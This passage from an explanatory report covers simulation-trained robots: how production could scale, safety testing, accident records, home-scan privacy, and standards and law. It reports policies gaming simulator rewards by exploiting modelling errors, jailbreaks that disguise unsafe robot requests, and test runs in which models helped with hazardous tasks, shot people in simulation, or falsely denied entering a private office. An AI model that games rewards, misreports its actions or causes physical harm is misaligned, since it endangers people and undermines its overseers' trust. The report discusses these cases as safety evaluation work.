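They base these ranges partly on wartime production. For example, US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In their most comparable cases, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The comparison could mislead in either direction. Useful robots might attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order car factories to switch products.

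Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million of one important type a year, and each humanoid in the estimate needs six, so current production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, because the parts don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making.

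Robots should get cheaper as production rises. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 today and assumes that the price falls by 20% each time output doubles, a middling rate compared with other industries. The price would then reach Binder's $30,000 after between five and six doublings, when output had grown from Todd's starting point of 10,000 robots a year to roughly 420,000. That is close to the most that today's supply of reducers would allow.

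A better simulator could help a robot do more with cheap hardware, and Denain and Rivière note that software has often made up for simple grippers. But a simulator would not build these factories or gearboxes, and it would leave most of the practical problems of running robots unsolved. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists cost, dexterity, sustained uptime and safety around people as the main hurdles for humanoids.

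Uptime is particularly important because Binder assumes that one robot, working nearly around the clock, replaces about four people. If a robot does ten-minute jobs all day and night with a 99% success rate, the rate that GEN-1 reached on its best tasks, it will fail about 1.4 times a day, and ten million such robots would fail about 14 million times a day. Many failures would be harmless, but someone or something would have to notice each one. Simulation can help a policy recover from mistakes such as dropping a part, but the robots would still need physical repairs, such as replacing worn gears.

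Simulation also takes physical work, since engineers have to calibrate it against real machines. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes this calibration as costly and recommends combining AI with established engineering methods. Outside factories, each new kind of site may need its own measurements, permits and safety approval.

### How earlier robot forecasts have fared

Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus humanoids would be working in the company's factories by the end of 2025. Eighteen months after the prediction, when Tesla reported its results for the second quarter of 2026, it had not publicly disclosed any verified units from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Musk told analysts that Optimus would be Tesla's hardest product to scale up, partly because the robot's parts had no supply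 chain. Better training in simulation would not have solved the supply problem.

One missed target from a company promoting its own product is weak evidence about forecasting in general, and other forecasters have raised their figures. Bessemer (2026), an investor in the field, notes that Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the robotics market in 2035 sixfold in one year, to $38 billion. A forecast that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for planning. Sales are also a rough measure of progress, because companies currently buy most humanoids for research or marketing.

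In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, 35 forecasters predicted how US employment in these jobs would compare with its 2025 level in years such as 2030 and 2035. One reason listed for expecting slow change is that humanoid and four-legged robots aren't ready for mass deployment, while cheap leasing is a reason to expect faster change. The outcome will be easy to check but hard to interpret. Employment could fall because of a recession rather than robots, or rise because online shopping grew faster than automation. The result also couldn't separate the effect of simulated training from that of better motors or cheaper batteries.

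Extrapolating simple trends is no more reliable. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, and Denain and Rivière calculate that factories would make about 75 million in 2031 if this continued. They think the trend is probably anomalous because it started from a few hundred robots, and their own scenario assumes that the doubling time will lengthen to nine months by the end of 2027. Doubling every nine months for six years, starting from 16,000 robots, would bring production to about 4 million a year, roughly an eighteenth as many.

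## Safety evidence: failures, tests, accidents and rules

A policy that learns by trial and error may fail thousands of times, but in a simulator those failures can't break a mug or hit a person. When the University of Washington announced RialTo and URDFormer, Gupta gave safety as one reason for the work, saying "you can't have poorly trained robots breaking things and hurting people".

This is a strong argument for practising in simulation, however crude the simulator is, but a weaker argument that the finished policy will be safe. Its safety depends on whether the training and tests included the situations in which the policy would do harm, and whether the simulator reproduced those situations accurately.

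### Policies that exploit a simulator's mistakes

Torne and colleagues tried to train RialTo's policies on five tasks using reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Even in simulation, the policies never succeeded at three of the tasks and placed a plate in a rack only 2% of the time. They did open the toaster, because a misplaced joint in the simulated toaster let them open it by pushing from below. The simulator counted this as a success because the reward only checked whether the toaster ended up open.

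On a real kitchen counter, the same push would leave the toaster shut and could tip it over. Torne and colleagues call such behaviour unsafe. To correct it, they added a term to the training objective that keeps the policy close to demonstrations. The problem did not show up in the simulated score, so someone had to watch what the robot was doing.

Policies can exploit learned simulators too. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to predict what happens next in a simple video game where the player dodges fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside those predictions. When the predictions contained little randomness, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived an average of 2,086 of 2,100 possible time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. More randomness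 made the flaw harder to exploit, and the average in the real game rose to 1,092. Today's video models are far more accurate, but training a policy inside one still rewards it for exploiting the model's errors.

Wrong guesses about mass and friction are also dangerous, because they can make a robot grip too weakly. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold a mass m only if N ≥ mg/(2μ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. A 0.6 kg mug full of hot coffee with μ = 0.6 needs about 5 newtons per finger. If the mug is wet and μ is 0.3, it needs about 10 newtons, and a policy that learned to press with 6 will drop it. The documented failures in the robot trials described earlier were toppled plates and books rather than injuries, but those trials mostly used slow-moving arms.

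### Whether AI models recognise physical danger

A robot can also cause harm by successfully doing a task it should have refused. Roboticists use the term "semantic safety" for following commonsense rules, such as not putting plastic on a hot stove. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of semantic safety, called ASIMOV, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They also wrote "constitutions", which are sets of plain-language rules that a model consults before acting, and revised them automatically.

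An updated version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts. In the first, models judge how likely and how severe an injury would be. In the second, they must work within a particular robot's physical limits, such as the most force it may use. In the third, they watch danger develop in a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarises the main result. When models had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together, every leading model broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. The models tested were from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the result probably understates what current ones can do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input.

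Google DeepMind has since added two tests. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced one of them, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July. The test covers models that plan a robot's work and pass commands to a separate movement model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. Parada says Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the company's safest robotics model so far, based on how well it follows safety constraints and responds to people nearby.

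ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, tests resistance to people who disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. Sermanet and colleagues cite successful attacks of this general kind on commercial robots. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, but did not say that the 99.5% was a score on the new benchmark. If the figure means that one attack in 200 works, someone who tried 200 independent attacks would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

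Other groups have tested how general models behave when they control robots. The robotics group Robocurve ran 300 trials on real two-armed robots with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, asking for five hazardous tasks that included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them by one model on one task. That doesn't quite match the figure in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026), because 22 refusals would leave at most 93% if each one ended the trial, but refusals were clearly rare. A model might reasonably agree to stab a doll, since that hurts nobody, but agreeing to mix bleach with other chemicals is harder to excuse.

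*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. In simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team attributes the gap mainly to models failing to understand their surroundings, which better vision might fix. But in 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office when it knew or suspected that it had, and better vision would not fix that. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often they would happen in a home.

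*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulated a delivery robot whose tools included a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

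### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

A model that shoots no one in 30 runs of a scene could still shoot someone there nearly one time in ten. If a model does something with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 runs, that chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so 30 clean runs rule out only rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. When p is small, the highest rate that n clean runs cannot rule out at that confidence is about 3/n.

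The table applies this to physical trials, at the 2.4 minutes per attempt that Ma and colleagues cited for one evaluation.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time for one robot, working nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 72 minutes |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 days |

A robot that does 30 chores a day completes about 11,000 a year, so a dangerous failure once in 100,000 chores would happen to roughly one household in nine each year. Ruling out that rate takes 300,000 trials without such a failure, and changing the robot's control policy would mean starting again. A fleet of 10,000 home robots could finish the trials in a day, but that would mean testing on customers. Only simulation can supply that many trials before release.

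Simulated trials can reveal a failure only if the simulator can produce it. Suppose a gripper drops one glass in 10,000 because condensation has made it slippery. A simulator in which every glass is dry would never record such a drop, however many trials it ran. Close agreement between average simulated and real scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because a failure this rare hardly affects the average.

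Testers need far fewer trials if they know which conditions cause failures, but the hard part is thinking of those conditions. If one glass in 100 is wet and the gripper drops one wet glass in 100, testers would need about 30,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it drop a wet glass, but only about 300 if every glass were wet.

### Searching for hazards in a video model

Google DeepMind has partly automated that search. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model takes the current images from a robot's four cameras and a sequence of future robot positions, and predicts what all four cameras will show.

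The team first checked the video model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were misspelled or in another language. The video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

An image editor then added new objects and backgrounds to the opening pictures, and the team recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that nearby soft toys would affect its success least, a coloured cloth would affect it more and an unfamiliar object to pick up would affect it most. Predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across these conditions. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached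 for a more familiar banana.

To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated pairs of requests and pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, the danger had to depend on both the picture and the request, and something had to be ambiguous, such as which bottle the user meant. These conditions excluded openly dangerous requests, which a filter could catch without running the policy.

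In one scene the request was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the predicted gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. "Close the laptop" is a harmless request in most scenes, so checking only the wording would not have revealed the problem.

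Choromanski and colleagues give examples of hazards the search found but don't report what share it missed. False alarms do little harm, because a careful real test can dismiss them, but a missed hazard could reach a customer. The simulated episodes last only eight seconds, too short to show a robot putting a pan on the stove and leaving it there. The model also has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Video search is therefore a good way to find some dangerous behaviours before anyone gets hurt, but it can't show that a policy has none.

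### What accident records count

Real accidents are the most direct evidence about safety, but the available records mostly describe older, fixed industrial robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the national register of fatal work injuries for mentions of robots and found 41 deaths. In most of them, a stationary robot moving under its own power struck a worker, often during maintenance.

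Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied severe injuries that employers reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2015 and 2022. They found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, and many of the injuries were amputated fingers. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mainly caused broken legs and feet.

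These reports cover hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes. They leave out lesser injuries, near misses, most workplaces in the states that run their own safety programmes, and injuries to people who were not at work. They don't give the hours that robots operated, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. They also don't reliably show whether a robot was running a learned policy or a fixed program. The small totals therefore provide almost no evidence about how safe a learned policy would be in a kitchen.

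Reports of near misses may be the most useful missing information, because near misses are more common than injuries. One alleged near miss became public only through a lawsuit, when a former safety engineer at Figure claimed in November 2025 that a malfunctioning humanoid had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed the engineer's claims.

Injuries at home might appear in NEISS, a US system that collects reports from a sample of hospital emergency departments. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes ASIMOV-2.0, which already draws on NEISS for realistic injury scenarios. But NEISS reports would also lack the robots' operating hours. The reporting system for self-driving cars is a better example to follow. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes, and researchers can combine these reports with mileage to compare the cars with human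 drivers.

### Home scans and military use

A home scan detailed enough for a robot to practise in shows the layout and many of the owners' belongings. A Gaussian splat of a room can include medicine bottles, letters or a child's drawings, even though a robot doesn't need these to practise opening a drawer.

Images from home robots have leaked before. In MIT Technology Review's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?*, Guo (2022) traced intimate pictures to test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaner. iRobot had sent recordings to a contractor for labelling, and workers posted some in online groups. iRobot said the people recorded had agreed to share their data. A system that sends room photos to an outside model, as RoboSnap does, creates a similar risk.

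Developers could remove people and documents from a scan before it leaves the phone, or keep only the objects a task requires. This might reduce performance only slightly. Tian and colleagues used rooms that only loosely resembled the test sites to train policies that worked on real robots. Teleoperation, the main alternative, can be more intrusive, since a stranger may watch the home live.

The same methods could help armed forces. The US Army's One World Terrain programme turns aerial images into three-dimensional terrain for training soldiers, and a robot could in principle rehearse in a reconstructed building before entering it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that specialised robots already patrol battlefields, but don't say that these robots trained in reconstructed scenes. Kezin and colleagues used an armed delivery robot to test general models, and that test isn't evidence about any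 military system.

In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. The pledge is voluntary and cannot stop a buyer from adding a weapon. The EU's AI Act wouldn't prevent this either, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### Standards and law in December 2026

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the installation around it. Whoever installs a robot has to identify the hazards of each job and reduce them. The 2025 edition includes rules for robots that share space with people, which used to be in a separate document. The installer can limit how hard the robot can touch someone, or make it stop before anyone comes within reach.

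The stopping rule can keep a robot safe whatever its policy does, because the required distance doesn't depend on the robot's task or how the robot learned it. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to notice and another 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and perhaps 0.15 metres while braking. The robot therefore has to react when the person is at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

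It does depend on a fast and reliable sensor. If a model took two seconds to detect the person, the distance would grow to about 5.8 metres. Google DeepMind's robotics models can detect people and trigger a stop, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Good test results fall far short of what a safety rating requires. ISO 13849-1, which engineers use to rate safety controls, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours at its second-highest level. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one robot. Engineers normally reach such levels with simple, duplicated circuits whose failures they can analyse. Jindal and colleagues name ISO 13849-1 as a goal for AI systems. A model that breaks constraints in 30% of test questions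 is far from that goal, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Stopping is also harder for a robot that balances. An arm bolted to the floor can safely lose power, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must balance. Home robots come under ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. In the US, OSHA has no robot-specific regulation and relies on general duties and voluntary standards.

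The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Unlike the directive it replaces, it explicitly covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. Manufacturers must assess hazards that could arise from intended changes in a machine's behaviour. The control system must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An outside body must assess any self-evolving, machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping a robot arm.

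A learned policy that only moves the arm does not automatically need that outside assessment, as long as a separate system keeps people safe. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the safety system separate from the learned policy.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for AI that serves as a safety component in products needing outside assessment. These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Lawmakers also debated leaving machinery to the EU's separate machinery regulation.

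AI developers' safety frameworks largely leave robots to other rules. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research, but none had a separate threshold for controlling robots. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise assesses weapons and cyberattacks as misuse risks. Robot skills could still matter indirectly, for example if a model could do the laboratory work for a weapon as well as describe it. The frameworks also focus mainly on the most capable models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that smaller models can cause harm in a physical setting, and the model that brought the knife was Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

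Terms of use fill part of the gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that would rule out even ordinary tasks such as carrying a kettle past a child. The restriction helps settle who is responsible for any harm, but it doesn't make the robot safer.

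### When a robot learns a new skill overnight

*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, October 2026) described how the model built a simulated copy of a pedal bin so that Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, could learn to step on the pedal and throw away soda cans. A home robot that learned this way every night could have a new skill by morning that no one had considered when the manufacturer assessed its risks.

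Many of the robot's physical limits, such as its weight, top speed, motor strength and stopping distance, would be the same as the day before. But a new skill can change what it holds. A push of 10 newtons through a rubber pad of 4 square centimetres is gentle, while the same push through a knife point of 1 square millimetre produces 400 times the pressure. A force limit that makes an empty gripper harmless would therefore not protect people once the robot has learned to chop vegetables with a knife.

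ISO 10218 can handle such a change in a factory because the installer reassesses the risks when the job changes. This works only if somebody knows the job has changed and has time to do the assessment. In a home, the owner would have to do it alongside everyday tasks.

The EU rules allow for machines that change, but expect manufacturers to define the range of change in advance. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change can count as a substantial modification only if the original manufacturer had not planned for it. Whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes responsible as a manufacturer. The AI Act similarly exempts changes made by a system that keeps learning if its provider specified them at the first assessment. These rules work well for a robot that learns to open one more kind of drawer, but they are harder to apply to one that can practise whatever its owner asks for, because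 a description like "household tasks" hardly defines the range of change.

One answer is to approve limits instead of skills. The manufacturer could certify which objects the robot may hold, how fast it may move with each and how close it may come to people. Separate safety hardware could enforce as many of these limits as possible, and the robot could learn any skill within them. Speed and distance limits are easy to enforce in hardware, but recognising a prohibited object such as a knife takes a vision model, so the manufacturer would still have to certify a learned system.

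Another answer is to hold back each new skill until it passes a set of simulated tests and a few supervised real ones. The simulated tests should run in a different simulator from the one used for training, because a policy that learned to open a simulated toaster with a misplaced joint would pass a test in the same scene. *ARC* similarly points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but does not certify a complete robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site.

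Safety evidence from one robot body also doesn't automatically apply to another with different brakes, reach and weight. Parada reports that Google's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a commentary on the release, argues that this quick adaptation widens the gap between a demonstration and a robot that a company can deploy and be liable for. Even 200 trials without a failure on the new robot would be compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%.

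### Whether physical limits leave time to adapt

Some of these problems may be manageable because robots spread slowly. A company has to build, ship and repair every machine, and Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production will be in the low millions a year by 2030, even under strong demand. And a dangerous robot can injure only the people near it. Early accidents would probably happen while fleets were small, giving regulators, insurers and manufacturers a chance to respond before most homes had a robot.

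Past robot forecasts are a reason for some patience. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of predictions, including a Wall Street analyst's remark in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. They still think the evidence now suggests that robots are coming.

The opposing argument is that software can change much faster than hardware. In one night, a company can send a new policy, along with any flaw in it, to every robot it has sold. Many machines that could receive better software already exist, including industrial robots and drones. General models are also improving quickly at controlling robots. In XDOF's trials, success roughly doubled in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic found that its latest models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely with a robot dog, but it sees a pattern in which models first help people, then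 people help models, and finally models do most of the work.

Safety standards change slowly. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 came 14 years after the previous edition. If useful home robots require new hands, joints and batteries, developing that hardware may take long enough for the rules to catch up. If better software makes existing robots much more capable, the rules will have much less time, and safety will depend on how carefully companies test their updates and release them in stages. In either case, it would help to have limits on force, speed and distance that are separate from the learned policy, because updating the policy would not remove them.
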